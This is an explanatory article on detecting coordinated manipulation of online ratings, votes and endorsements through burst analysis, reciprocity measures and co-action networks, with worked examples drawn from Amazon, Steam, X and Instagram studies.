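# Detecting manipulation in public ratings and votes: bursts, reciprocal endorsement and network clusters

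## How public scores are formed and how organised groups move them

Online shops, social networks, academic conferences and grant schemes compute scores from many people's votes and publish them. A product page shows an average number of stars, and a conference ranks papers by its reviewers' marks. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking programme on the social network X, shows a note under a post once contributors who usually disagree have rated the note helpful. In quadratic funding, a project's share of the grant money depends on both how many people donate to it and how much they give. The resulting score, ranking or status is an *aggregate*, and anyone whose rating, vote, endorsement or donation counts towards it is a *rater*.

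Aggregates influence where money and attention go, so organised groups try to move them. A *campaign* is an organised effort to move an aggregate with votes that do not reflect the voters' own independent opinions. Analysts look for campaigns in records of who voted for what and when, often relying on three behavioural signs. A *burst* is a period of much denser activity than usual for an item or account. *Reciprocity* is the share of endorsements that the endorsed person returns. A *co-action network* links accounts that act on the same items, often close together in time, so accounts that behave alike form clusters. A platform that finds one of these signs can remove the suspect votes or give them less weight.

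### Independent errors and a shared push

The usual case for trusting a crowd goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, summarise the theorem as saying that a group's collective decision improves as the group grows if its members are individually competent and judge independently. They add that these assumptions rarely hold in practice.

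The theorem is appealing because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose each rating equals the item's quality plus the rater's own error, and the errors are independent, centre on zero and have a standard deviation of *s* stars. The average of *n* ratings then typically misses the true quality by about *s*/√*n*. If a share *f* of the votes is also shifted by *b* stars in the same direction, the average moves by *f* × *b*, however many votes there are.

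For example, an item might have 200 honest ratings on a five-star scale: 20 ones, 40 twos, 80 threes, 40 fours and 20 fives. Their mean is 3.0, with a chance error of about 0.08. If an attacker adds 40 fives, the total rises from 600 stars to 800 and the number of ratings from 200 to 240, so the mean rises to 3.33. The planted votes are one sixth of the total and each is two stars above the honest mean, so they shift the mean by 0.33, more than four times the chance error. With 2,000 honest ratings and 400 planted ones, the shift would still be 0.33, but the chance error would fall to about 0.02, making the wrong mean look more precise.

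Goyal and colleagues measure robustness by the squared difference between the score under attack and the score that honest raters alone would have produced. They also require the score to approach the item's true quality as ratings accumulate, because otherwise a system that always gave every item 3.0 stars would count as perfectly robust.

### The mean, the median and the threshold

On a capped scale, every planted top rating raises the mean unless it is already at the maximum. The number needed to reach a target follows from the definition of the mean. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives it as *k* = *n*(τ − *m*)/(*v* − τ), where *n* is the number of existing ratings, *m* their mean, τ the target and *v* the top of the scale. For the item above, 40 fives raise the mean to 3.33, 200 raise it to 4.0 and 600 raise it to 4.5.

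Manipulation is far easier without a cap. A statistic's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move it by any amount, and the mean's breakdown point is zero. Xiong and colleagues studied ERC-8004, a protocol that records ratings of AI agents on public blockchains and accepts values up to 10<sup>38</sup>. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have taken that score to zero. Even with a cap at 100, the typical agent would have needed only one extra top rating to reach a score of 90, because most agents had so few ratings.

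The median, the middle rating when all are sorted, has a breakdown point of about one half. It stays at 3 after the 40 planted fives because the middle of the 240 votes still falls among the 80 honest threes. But an attacker can move it off 3 with fewer than half the votes.

| Planted fives | Share of all votes | Mean | Median | Votes at four or five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 3 | 30% |
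| 40 | 17% | 3.33 | 3 | 42% |
| 81 | 29% | 3.58 | 4 | 50.2% |
| 161 | 45% | 3.89 | 5 | 61% |

At 81 planted votes, the median jumps a whole star and ends up further from the honest value than the mean does. The number of planted votes needed to cause a jump depends on how the honest votes are distributed. If 100 people give one star and 100 give five, the mean is again 3.0, and one planted five-star vote moves the median from 3 to 5. A median therefore protects an item's score when honest raters broadly agree, but hardly at all when they are divided.

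*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) proves that a single reviewer cannot bring a paper's median score closer to their own view by misreporting it. A reviewer whose score is above the median changes nothing by raising it, and dropping it below the median can only move the median away from their view. The proof assumes one vote per person, so it does not cover an attacker who votes from 40 accounts.

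Under a threshold rule, an item gains some status when its share of favourable votes passes a fixed mark. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) analyse how high the mark must be when some voters are fake in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*. Suppose fake votes make up a share σ of the total and all favour a proposal. If no more than half of the honest voters support it, its share of favourable votes is at most (1 − σ)/2 + σ, or 1/2 + σ/2. Requiring a larger share than this stops the attacker from passing anything that lacks an honest majority. With 40 fake votes among 240, the mark is 58.3%, so a proposal needs more than 140 votes.

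The attacker can also vote no. Honest voters then hold a share of 1 − σ and can pass a proposal only if 1 − σ exceeds 1/2 + σ/2, so σ must be below one third. Meir and colleagues prove that no voting rule can offer both protections beyond that point. Abstention lowers the limit. If honest people who don't vote make up a share μ of everyone, and their views may differ from the voters' in the worst possible way, the condition becomes 3σ + 2μ < 1. With fake voters at a tenth of the population, honest abstention has to stay under 35%. Real turnout is often much too low to meet that condition. In a 2006 budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. If the honest people who vote are a random sample of all honest people, the limit returns to one third of the votes cast, but people who choose to rate things are seldom a random sample.

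Platforms also attach thresholds to averages, and a few ratings can matter a great deal when a score is close to one. According to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, the game store Steam is less likely to feature a game whose share of positive reviews drops below 40%. A game with 84 positive reviews out of 200 stands at 42%, and eleven more negative reviews would take it below 40%. Feedback can enlarge such effects. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) examines systems that give popular items more exposure, and finds that one malicious reviewer can exploit them without a large coordinated group. A few targeted ratings did more damage than a broad attack, although users who react against popularity partly offset the damage.

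### Who casts the planted votes

*Sybil accounts* are several accounts that one person or organisation runs and presents as separate people. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites John Douceur's result that no system can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The ERC-8004 protocol bars an agent's owner from rating it, but accounts cost almost nothing, so an owner can get round the ban by opening a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues traced the wallets that first funded each reviewer and found that reviewers with a shared funder made up 73.5% of all reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. The median cost of a rating ranged from $0.0027 to $0.055. Without the flagged ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have had no valid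 rating left. A shared funder is strong evidence of a single operator but not proof, so some of those reviewers may have been independent.

*Collusion* is an agreement among real, distinct people to vote for one another or for a shared target. Prost's examples include citation cartels, in which researchers cite each other to raise their standing. Identity checks do not help against colluding groups, because every member passes.

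Paid raters are also often real people, but they don't need to know one another. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how sellers recruit them through Facebook and specialised websites, offering free products or commissions for five-star reviews. As platforms have improved detection, the brokers have developed ways to evade it. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving such reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

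Open mobilisation is much harder to classify. Someone publicly asks people to vote, and real people with one account each do so, unpaid and often with conviction. Steamworks calls the hostile version a review bomb, in which many players use reviews to voice unhappiness, lower a score and provoke a response. Unlike a campaign's voters, these voters report their own opinion, but their votes are hardly independent, since they voted because someone asked them to.

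Platforms resolve the ambiguity in different ways. Steam's owner, Valve, discounts a wave of reviews if its topic is "unrelated to the likelihood that future purchasers will be happy", a phrase quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *Steam removes "off-topic review bombs" from overall game review scores*. In 2019, after "long debates", Valve classed complaints about copy protection and licence changes as off-topic, reasoning that the general player cares less about them, Kotaku reported. That decision is in tension with Steam's present guidance, which counts complaints about a company's business practices as valid feedback. When Valve ran its tool for finding abnormal activity over all existing reviews, off-topic review bombs accounted for only a small part of what it found, according to Gamereactor's *Valve removing offtopic review bombs from Steam scores*.

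Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, instead bases its definition on identity. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" only for operations in which false identities are central, whatever the content or ideology. A thousand real customers who answer a public call would fall outside that definition, though coordinated harassment by real people can still break Meta's separate rule on brigading. Steam could therefore exclude a wave of votes from its score even though the same wave would break no rule about fake accounts on Facebook, and detection methods can't determine which treatment is right.

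### How analysts measure a detector's mistakes

In the example of the 240 raters, a detector might flag 30 of the 40 planted accounts and 10 of the 200 honest ones. Its *recall*, the share of manipulators that it flags, is then 75%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of honest raters that it flags, is 5%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that are manipulators, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The same detector would have far lower precision on a site where manipulators are rare. If the platform drops the 40 flagged votes, and the 10 honest votes among them average the same as the other honest votes, the mean falls from 3.33 to 3.10.

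A detector also needs a *null model*, a model of how much similarity or synchrony would appear if accounts acted independently. Chance alone makes any sample of ratings differ from the expected pattern. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measure this difference as the average distance, in stars, that the ratings would have to move to restore the expected pattern, and then subtract the distance that chance would produce. If the expected pattern is the honest one above, the 40 fives create a distance of 0.33. Chance would create about 0.08 among 240 ratings, leaving about a quarter of a star unexplained. Guo and colleagues caution that such a remainder does not by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility. An item that has improved would also leave one.

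*Ground truth* is the correct answer used to score a detector, in this case which accounts really belonged to a campaign. Researchers can rarely observe it because it depends on who controls an account and why its owner voted, so they mostly use the platforms' own decisions. Platforms can see more than outsiders, and they publish some of what they remove; Meta has reported more than 200 takedowns of covert influence, espionage, mass-reporting and brigading networks since 2017. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025), for example, tests its methods on a dataset that labels accounts from a Russian *information operation* (a covert, organised influence campaign on social media) alongside ordinary control accounts.

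Labels taken from a platform count accounts from any campaign it missed as honest, so a detector is penalised for catching them. Labels can also make a test circular, because a burst detector would naturally score well against labels that a burst rule produced. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset for detecting coordinated agents on the network Moltbook, takes its labels from moderation signals and rules about bursts. It cautions that these labels may include both false positives and false negatives, and that they do not establish intent. The main alternative is for researchers to simulate the attack. Guo and colleagues inserted synthetic accounts into historical Amazon reviews, which makes the membership of the group certain but leaves open whether real attackers behave that way.

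### Honest groups show the same signs

Bursts, reciprocal endorsement and network clusters can all have innocent causes. Fans rate an album on the night it comes out, colleagues endorse people who have endorsed them, and members of a club or profession take an interest in the same few items. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls it organic synchronisation when users converge on similar behaviour without any agreement, and notes that coordinated accounts also tend to act in bursts around critical events. Big news will therefore often set off organic and coordinated bursts at the same time.

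*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives activists and grassroots initiatives as examples of coordinated but authentic behaviour, and one person with a single fake account as an example of inauthentic behaviour without coordination. It reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited results in telling whether it is authentic. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) found accounts that posted in synchrony to promote donations for families in Gaza, reused profile pictures and mostly had usernames ending in "family". The study describes them as likely to be inauthentic. That may well be right, but relatives or volunteers who shared a template for their appeals could have left much the same traces.

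A system that treats every connected group as suspect, and ignores its members' votes on one another, discards expert judgement along with traded favours. Scientists who work on one theme cite and review each other heavily, as Prost observes, and a small group can abuse a simple scoring system by trading citations. But the same scientists are usually best able to judge each other's work.

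## Bursts of activity as a sign of manipulation

Planted votes often arrive close together because the person organising them wants a product to rank well by a certain date. Analysts can look for these bursts by summarising the timing of the whole series of votes in one number, or by searching the series for days with unusually many votes. However, honest enthusiasm also produces bursts, and an organiser who can wait can avoid them by spreading the votes out.

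### Measuring burstiness

Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, proposed measuring burstiness from the gaps between consecutive events. Their burstiness coefficient, as Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, give it, compares the mean gap *m* with the standard deviation of the gaps *s*:

*B* = (*s* − *m*)/(*s* + *m*)

If events come at equal intervals, *s* is zero and *B* is −1. If they come at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), *s* equals *m* and *B* is 0. *B* approaches 1 when a few very long gaps separate tight groups of events.

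If six votes arrive with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96 minutes, the mean gap is 20 minutes. Four gaps are 19 minutes below the mean and one is 76 minutes above it, so the variance is (4 × 361 + 5,776)/5 = 1,444 and the standard deviation is 38 minutes. *B* is therefore (38 − 20)/(38 + 20), or 0.31. If the votes had arrived exactly 20 minutes apart, *B* would have been −1.

A value of 0.31 looks moderate, but it is close to the highest that five gaps can produce. The standard deviation of *n* gaps cannot exceed √(*n* − 1) times their mean, which caps *B* at 0.33 for five gaps, 0.5 for ten and 0.82 for a hundred. Kim and Jo therefore suggest a corrected coefficient. With *r* = *s*/*m*, it is

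*A* = (√(*n* + 1) × *r* − √(*n* − 1)) / ((√(*n* + 1) − 2) × *r* + √(*n* − 1))

The corrected value equals −1 for a regular series, 0 for a typical random one and 1 for the burstiest series possible at that length. The five gaps above have an *r* of 1.9 and a corrected value of 0.93. Kim and Jo tested *B* with and without the correction on about 698 million tweets from 5.5 million accounts in the United States. The cap on *B* was clearly visible among accounts with few tweets, and the correction removed it. But a high corrected value from as few as six events is weak evidence of manipulation. Someone who rates five films on a Friday evening and a sixth the following week would score about as high as the six votes above.

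*B* also does not depend on the order of the gaps. Goh and Barabási rearranged the gaps in a random series so that short ones tended to follow short ones. The series then looked bursty, although its set of gaps, and therefore *B*, had not changed. They measure this ordering with a separate memory coefficient, the correlation between each gap and the next.

*B* misses some bursty series. Stadlan, Birkett and Rife (2026), in *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives*, show that it turns negative for some heavy-tailed distributions, in which very long gaps are much more common than they would be by chance. In their simulations, the average *B* was still too low in samples of more than a thousand events. They instead divide the distance from the median gap to the 99th percentile by the distance from the median to the 75th. Random arrivals give a ratio of about 5.6, and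 a higher ratio indicates burstiness. A single extreme gap barely changes this ratio, but below about 100 events it is less certain than *B*, so it is of little use for a rater who has voted a dozen times. The two measures gave opposite results when Stadlan and colleagues reanalysed small body movements recorded by wearable sensors. Resting adults' movements were bursty according to the ratio but more regular than random according to *B*.

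### Tracing reviewers through shared bursts

A coefficient for a whole series does not show when a burst happened or who took part in it. *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* (Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) presents an early method for finding both in Amazon product reviews.

They divided each product's life, from its first review to its last, into two-week bins and counted the reviews in each. They then smoothed the counts into a curve and marked its peaks. They discarded peaks that consisted of a single review or fell in bins no busier than the product's average. They extended each remaining peak into the neighbouring bins for as long as these stayed busy, and treated all the reviews in that span as one burst. These criteria are easy to meet. A product with 20 reviews over two years averages about 0.4 per bin, so two reviews in the same bin could count as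 a burst.

Both television advertisements and attacks can cause bursts of reviews. Fei and colleagues assumed that most reviews in any one burst are of the same kind, since they come mainly from real customers if an advertisement caused the burst and from fake ones if an attack did. They therefore linked every pair of reviewers who shared a burst. They classed each reviewer as a spammer, a non-spammer or "mixed", meaning someone who writes both paid and sincere reviews.

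Fei and colleagues first examined each reviewer's own record. They based their starting guess about a reviewer on the share of that person's reviews without Amazon's "Verified Purchase" mark. They then averaged four other measures: how far the reviewer's ratings strayed from other people's, what share of their reviews fell in bursts, how similar their reviews were to one another in wording, and how tightly their burst reviews were packed in time. Reviewers whose burst reviews were spread over more than two months scored zero on the last measure.

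An algorithm called belief propagation then used the links between reviewers to estimate how likely each one was to be a spammer, mixed or a non-spammer. It assumes that a spammer's neighbour is a spammer with probability 0.4, mixed with probability 0.35 and a non-spammer with probability 0.25. A non-spammer's neighbour is a non-spammer with probability 0.4, mixed with probability 0.35 and a spammer with probability 0.25, while a mixed reviewer's neighbour is equally likely to be any of the three. In each round, the algorithm sends a message along every link, combining the sender's own record with the messages the sender has received from its other neighbours. It multiplies the messages arriving at each reviewer by the evidence from that reviewer's record, rescales the three results to sum to one, and repeats until the results stabilise. On the Amazon data this took fewer than 20 rounds.

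Multiplying the neighbours' influences gives them a large combined effect. If a reviewer's own record is neutral, one neighbour who is certainly a spammer puts the probability that the reviewer is one too at 40%. Six such neighbours raise it to 0.4<sup>6</sup>/(0.4<sup>6</sup> + 0.35<sup>6</sup> + 0.25<sup>6</sup>), or 66%, and leave only a 4% chance that the reviewer is honest throughout. The effect is milder in real cases because it is also uncertain whether the neighbours are spammers, but a genuine customer who happens to write in the same fortnight as spammers still starts at a disadvantage.

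The data consisted of 210,761 reviews by 50,704 reviewers in Amazon's software category. The method found 10,251 bursts, containing 4,465 reviewers who had written more than one review. It labelled 508 of these reviewers spammers and 794 non-spammers, and left the other 71% as mixed.

Nobody knew which reviewers were really spammers, so Fei and colleagues tested the labels indirectly. They trained a text classifier to distinguish the labelled spammers' reviews from the non-spammers' using only the words. With equal numbers of reviews from each group, guessing would be right half the time. They also asked three employees of an online shopping site to judge 50 reviewers that each method had labelled as spammers and 50 it had labelled as non-spammers.

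| Method | Labelled spammers | Text classifier's accuracy on burst reviews | Judged spammers among 50 so labelled | Judged spammers among 50 labelled non-spammers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clustering on the four clues | 899 | 57.5% | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Belief propagation with purchase marks only | 278 | 59.6% | 28 | 4 |
| Belief propagation with all the clues | 508 | 77.6% | 38 | 1 |

The full method's precision averaged about 76% in the judges' assessments. The weaker result from purchase marks alone suggests that shared bursts did not achieve this without the behavioural clues. The judges' briefing listed unusual posting activity as a sign of spam, so their verdicts were not wholly independent of the method. The text test was not entirely independent either, because one of the four clues compares wording. A spammer's near-identical reviews could also have been in both the training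 and the test data, which would make them easy to recognise. Fei and colleagues did not measure recall, because 4,465 profiles were too many to judge by hand, and neither test covered the mixed group.

In one convincing case, a product received seven reviews between 28 September and 10 October 2007, and the method labelled six of the seven reviewers as spammers. Six had never written a review with a purchase mark, six had posted at least three reviews in a single day, and six had reviewed other products of the same brand at about the same time, some of them with identical text. Almost all of the product's good reviews appeared in that fortnight, while the one-star reviews arrived gradually afterwards. The burst drew attention to these reviewers, but the case against them rests mostly on their other behaviour, as the seventh reviewer posted in the same burst and was not labelled.

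### Why honest activity comes in bursts

People act in bursts rather than at a steady random rate, even when nobody is organising them. Goh and Barabási found strong burstiness in records of emails, phone calls, library loans and print jobs. The gaps between human actions are heavy-tailed, meaning that people do several things in quick succession and then nothing for a long while. A *B* of 0 is therefore the wrong benchmark for raters. A detector that flags every account with a clearly positive *B* would flag ordinary people who rate things when they have a free evening, so the null model has to include the burstiness of honest accounts.

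Genuine activity also clusters around shared events. Stadlan and colleagues describe how calls to an emergency centre look random within a typical hour, but over a longer period storms, major accidents and holidays produce flurries of calls. Discounts, outages and newspaper reviews cause similar bursts of ratings.

The shape of a burst can at best separate a sudden push from a gradual spread, and either can be honest or planted. News reaches many people at once, so votes should jump and then fade, while word of mouth should build for some time before it peaks. But a paid order of reviews is also an outside shock, so it can produce the same shape as an advertisement. An organiser can also release votes in a slowly rising curve that looks like word of mouth.

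Organised activity can peak more slowly than other activity. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano et al., 2026), a large study of reposts on X, examined accounts that undo a repost and then repost the same post, which puts it back in their followers' timelines. It identified posts on which at least three habitual repeaters converged and made up at least half of all the repeaters. Activity around these posts took a median of six hours to peak, while activity around other repeatedly reposted posts typically peaked within the first hour. Treating a sudden peak as a sign of organisation would therefore have pointed to the wrong group of posts.

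Some campaigns leave a more distinctive trace because they delete their posts. On Twitter (now X), operators could make a phrase trend by having many accounts post it within a short time and then delete the posts almost immediately. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019) dates the first known case to June 2015 and describes the practice as mainstream by 2017. Its annotators counted a trend as an attack if the posts disappeared quickly and the first ten showed signs of automation, such as repeated text or random characters. Honest users have little reason to delete their posts together moments after posting them, so synchronised deletion is much better evidence of a campaign than synchronised posting.

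In *Large Engagement Networks for Classifying Coordinated Campaigns and Organic Twitter Trends*, Gopalakrishnan, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used this pattern to label 179 campaigns, which they compared with 135 organic trends. They then tested whether classifiers could tell the two apart from the network of users who had engaged with each trend, without data on the deletions. The best classifier was right about 75% of the time, compared with 57% for calling every trend a campaign. Removing the deletions therefore removed much of the difference between manufactured and real trends. Campaigns that leave their posts up would also need a different source of labels.

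### Choosing the time window

Anyone searching for synchronised activity has to decide how close in time two actions must be to count as synchronised. Suppose 500 people independently repost a popular post at random moments during one day, and an analyst links every pair who reposted in the same time window. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, chance would link about 14 with 10-second windows, about 5,200 with one-hour windows and all of them with a one-day window.

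In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven window lengths, from 10 seconds to a day, on data from 14 information operations. They linked accounts that had reposted the same post within a window, used an algorithm to sort the linked accounts into groups, and counted how many members of each group belonged to the known campaign.

In the shortest windows, groups with a majority of campaign accounts often contained almost no other users. Longer windows brought in more ordinary users who had reposted the same content. The campaigns also differed greatly in pace. In the Egypt and United Arab Emirates dataset and the Ghana and Nigeria dataset, more than 80% of even the small windows contained a campaign-majority group. In the Armenian dataset and one of the two Venezuelan datasets, small windows almost never did, so a detector with a one-minute window would have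 missed nearly all of that activity.

The high precision that Panayiotou and colleagues reported for short windows could be much lower in daily use. They calculated it only over windows that contained at least one campaign-majority group, so windows containing only innocent coincidences did not lower the figure. A platform without labels cannot identify and exclude those windows.

The Armenian and Venezuelan campaigns are exceptions to a common rule of thumb, because they were information operations but were not highly synchronised. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that harmful or inauthentic coordination is highly synchronised and that short time windows can often detect it, whereas looser, spontaneous group behaviour needs longer ones.

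Fixed windows can also separate reposts made close together. Two reposts at 11:59:50 and 12:00:10 are 20 seconds apart but fall in different clock hours. Panayiotou and colleagues tested overlapping windows, which should solve this, and found that overlaps of 50% and 80% changed precision and recall very little. They point out that their method already merged each window with the next, which may have had the same effect. Window length matters more than overlap, but no single length suited every campaign. An analyst can use several lengths at once, though this gives honest groups more chances to appear coordinated.

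### Steam's off-topic review periods

Steam combines automated burst detection with human judgment to deal with review bombs. According to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*, the system Valve introduced in 2019 used a tool that monitored every game for "anomalous review activity" in as close to real time as possible and alerted a team at the company. The team investigated the cause and, if it decided the surge was off-topic, marked the period, notified the developer and excluded reviews written in that period from the game's score.

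The rule was still in force in May 2026. Steamworks defines review bombing as "an anomalous change in volume and sentiment", so an unusual number of reviews must come with a change in sentiment. If the developer has broken a feature or introduced a bug, the negative reviews stay in the score and the developer's remedy is to fix the game. If the cause is unrelated to the product or the service, Valve removes the abnormal period from the score. Developers who think they are under attack can also ask Valve to look at the reviews, so a case can start without the tool.

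The excluded reviews remain visible on the site, and users can change a setting to have them counted again, as GamingOnLinux (2019) reported. But the exclusion covers every review of the game posted during a given period, including those from people who had nothing to do with the protest and people who liked the game.

Suppose a game has 1,000 reviews, 800 of them positive. In one week, 300 people post negative reviews over a matter that Valve considers off-topic. In the same week, a faulty update corrupts saved games, and 40 other customers post reviews, 30 of them negative. Counting every review, the score falls from 80% to 60.4%. Without the 300 protest reviews, it would be 77.9%, which reflects the faulty update. Removing the whole week returns the score to 80%, but also excludes the 40 other customers' reviews.

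Removing a whole period from the score is simpler than sorting its reviews, and Valve doesn't have to judge each reviewer's motives. But it also means that whether a review counts can depend, oddly, on when it was posted. According to Steamworks, a single review that a moderator flags as off-topic becomes less visible but still counts towards the score. A complaint about copy protection posted in a quiet month therefore counts even if it is flagged, but the same complaint doesn't count if it is posted in a week when hundreds of others post and Valve marks that week.

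The excluded reviews come mostly from real customers, because only accounts that bought the game on Steam and played it count towards the score. Valve ruled copy protection and licence terms off-topic, but conceded in a statement quoted by Stevivor's *Steam review bombs addressed by new Valve tool* that they "are an issue for some players". If new copy protection stops a buyer from playing offline, that buyer's complaint is about whether the game works, and future buyers might well want to hear it. Valve decides such cases itself, although it also sells the games.

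None of this makes the rule unreasonable, because shoppers would learn little about a game from a score that dropped 20 points every time its publisher annoyed people on social media.

### Campaigns without a burst

An organiser can evade all of these methods by spreading the votes out. Suppose the earlier item, with 200 honest ratings and 40 planted fives, receives its honest ratings over 200 days, about one a day. The planted fives raise the final mean by the same amount whether they arrive together or gradually. If the organiser delivers all 40 on one day, that day has about 41 ratings instead of one. If the organiser delivers one every five days, a typical two-week bin goes from 14 ratings to about 17. Chance alone moves a count of 14 up or down by nearly 4, so an increase of 3 does not stand out.

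Planted votes are somewhat easier to detect over a longer window. Over the full 200 days, 40 extra ratings are almost three times the chance variation of about 14. But an analyst could only use that comparison if they knew the item would have received 200 ratings without the planted ones, and real totals rise and fall with prices, seasons and advertising. By the end of the 200 days, the planted votes would also have been influencing buyers for months.

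Overly regular timing can reveal a slow campaign. Votes at exact five-day intervals have a *B* of −1, which is very unusual for people. Toya and colleagues found similar regularity on X. Where an account had reposted the same post at least five times, 17.8% of the series had gaps with a standard deviation below half their mean, equivalent to a *B* below −0.33. About two thirds of those series ran on a cycle of roughly 24 hours, and 94% of the regular reposts promoted Chinese-language content that was mostly commercial spam. The pattern was visible because the same account repeatedly reposted the same post. On most rating sites an account votes once per item, which leaves no series of gaps to measure, and honest votes arriving between the planted ones obscure their rhythm. A random delay before each planted vote would hide it further.

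Slow pacing also seems to have become more common among the groups that Toya and colleagues followed. In April 2025, 19.2% of newly targeted posts mainly showed synchrony on the scale of minutes. From October the share was 3% to 5%, while the typical interval between repeats lengthened from about 19 hours towards 24. Most of the accounts that acted in tight bursts were also among those that repeated at regular intervals, so the same operators may have changed their timing. Toya and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they did not track individual accounts over time. Over the whole year, 55.5% of the organised targets showed no synchrony beyond chance in a 60-second window. The researchers still found these targets because they looked for accounts that kept returning to repeat posts, whatever the interval.

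An organiser who kept the planted votes below four in any fortnight, as in the example above, would need more than 20 weeks to place all 40. That may suit a restaurant that wants a better rating by next year, but it is too slow for a product launch or a grant round that closes in two weeks. In those settings, a burst detector still limits how many votes an attacker can place in time, even if it catches only fast campaigns.

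## Reciprocal endorsement as a sign of manipulation

If two people agree to endorse each other, both endorsements stay on record, so the exchange remains visible even if they come months apart and cause no burst. But people also return endorsements out of politeness, friendship or shared expertise, and a group can trade favours without any two members endorsing each other.

### Measuring how many endorsements come back

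If each endorsement is a link from one person to another, reciprocity *r* is the share of links that are returned. Suppose 50 people make 200 endorsements, and 80 of these come from 40 pairs of people who endorsed each other. Then *r* is 80/200, or 0.40.

Some endorsements would come back by chance, especially in a busy group. Each of the 50 people could endorse 49 others, so there are 2,450 possible links, and the link density *a* is 200/2,450, or 0.082. If people chose at random whom to endorse, about 8% of the endorsements, or 16 of the 200, would come back. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, correct for this by calculating

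(*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

For the 50 people this gives (0.40 − 0.082)/(1 − 0.082), or 0.35. The corrected value is 1 if every endorsement is returned, 0 if endorsements are returned as often as expected by chance, and negative if they are returned less often. If the same people had made 980 endorsements, *a* would have been 0.40, and an *r* of 0.40 would have been no higher than expected by chance.

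A corrected value above zero is still normal. Garlaschelli and Loffredo calculated it for 133 real networks, from food webs to world trade, and none had a value of zero. The value was 0.19 for email messages at a university, 0.23 for a network of email address books and 0.52 for links between web pages. A value of 0.35 among 50 raters is therefore not suspicious by itself.

The corrected value also depends on who counts as a member of the group. If 25 of the 50 people never gave or received an endorsement, leaving them out would reduce the possible links to 600, raise the density to 0.33 and cut the corrected value from 0.35 to 0.10. Very active and very popular people also exchange links by chance more often than others. *Reciprocity of Networks with Degree Correlations and Arbitrary Degree Sequences* (2007) therefore derives the expected reciprocity from the number of links that each member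 sends and receives. This null model is fairer but still incomplete, because random networks with the same link counts do not reproduce the reciprocity of real ones, according to *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* (2024).

Three people can trade favours while *r* stays at zero. Ana endorses Ben, Ben endorses Carla and Carla endorses Ana, which makes a cycle of length three. An analyst can search for such cycles, but at the density above, random choices among the 50 people would create about 8 mutual pairs, 21 cycles of three and 61 cycles of four. Extending the search to catch larger rings will therefore also flag more people who have never made a deal.

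### Instagram pods and follow-back accounts

When two accounts endorse each other, sometimes only one of them is being used for manipulation. In *Following Their Footsteps*, DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) studied five services that promised Instagram users more followers and likes in exchange for their login details. Three of the services used a customer's account to follow and like strangers, expecting that some would respond in kind. DeKoven and colleagues call this reciprocity abuse. The strangers had not agreed to take part, so a detector that flagged everyone who returned a follow would wrongly flag them. The other two services made their customers' accounts follow and like one another.

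In a pod, members like and comment on one another's posts themselves. For *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) collected 1.8 million Instagram posts shared in more than 400 pods on the messaging app Telegram. Members must like or comment on other members' posts, as the pod's rules prescribe, before they can share a link to their own. Bots often enforce the rules and may remove members who don't reciprocate. The median pod had 156 members and the largest had 17,301. Pods with more than 10,000 members accounted for nearly 40% of the posts.

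In a pod of that size, the people who comment on a member's post are probably not the ones whose posts that member commented on. Each member can receive about as many comments as they give even if few pairs comment on each other's posts, so *r* may stay low. The classifier that Weerasinghe and colleagues built labels individual posts by how many likes and comments they have, how the comments are spread over time, and what the comments are about. It does not measure reciprocity.

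They trained the classifier on pod posts and on posts by randomly chosen accounts, matching the two sets for similar levels of engagement so that it could not score well just by picking out popular posts. They then tested it on posts held back from training and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random pod post a higher score than a random ordinary post. The best version had an AUC of 0.91 for pods that exchange likes and 0.94 for pods that exchange comments as well. In the second case it flagged 87% of the pod posts and 14% of the ordinary ones. It also flagged 91% of a further 5,000 pod posts, but that test included no ordinary posts, so it could not measure how often the classifier raises false alarms.

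A false positive rate of 14% is high when pods are rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from pods, the classifier would flag about 87 of them together with 1,386 ordinary posts, a precision of 6%. The classifier could help a platform choose posts for closer inspection, but it would be a poor basis for discounting likes automatically.

The detector's most useful clue was generic praise in comments, such as "great", "nice" and "love". It tended to wrongly flag ordinary posts where followers left such praise, and the pod posts it missed had less of it. Some pods require comments to meet a minimum length or relate to the caption, which makes the clue less useful.

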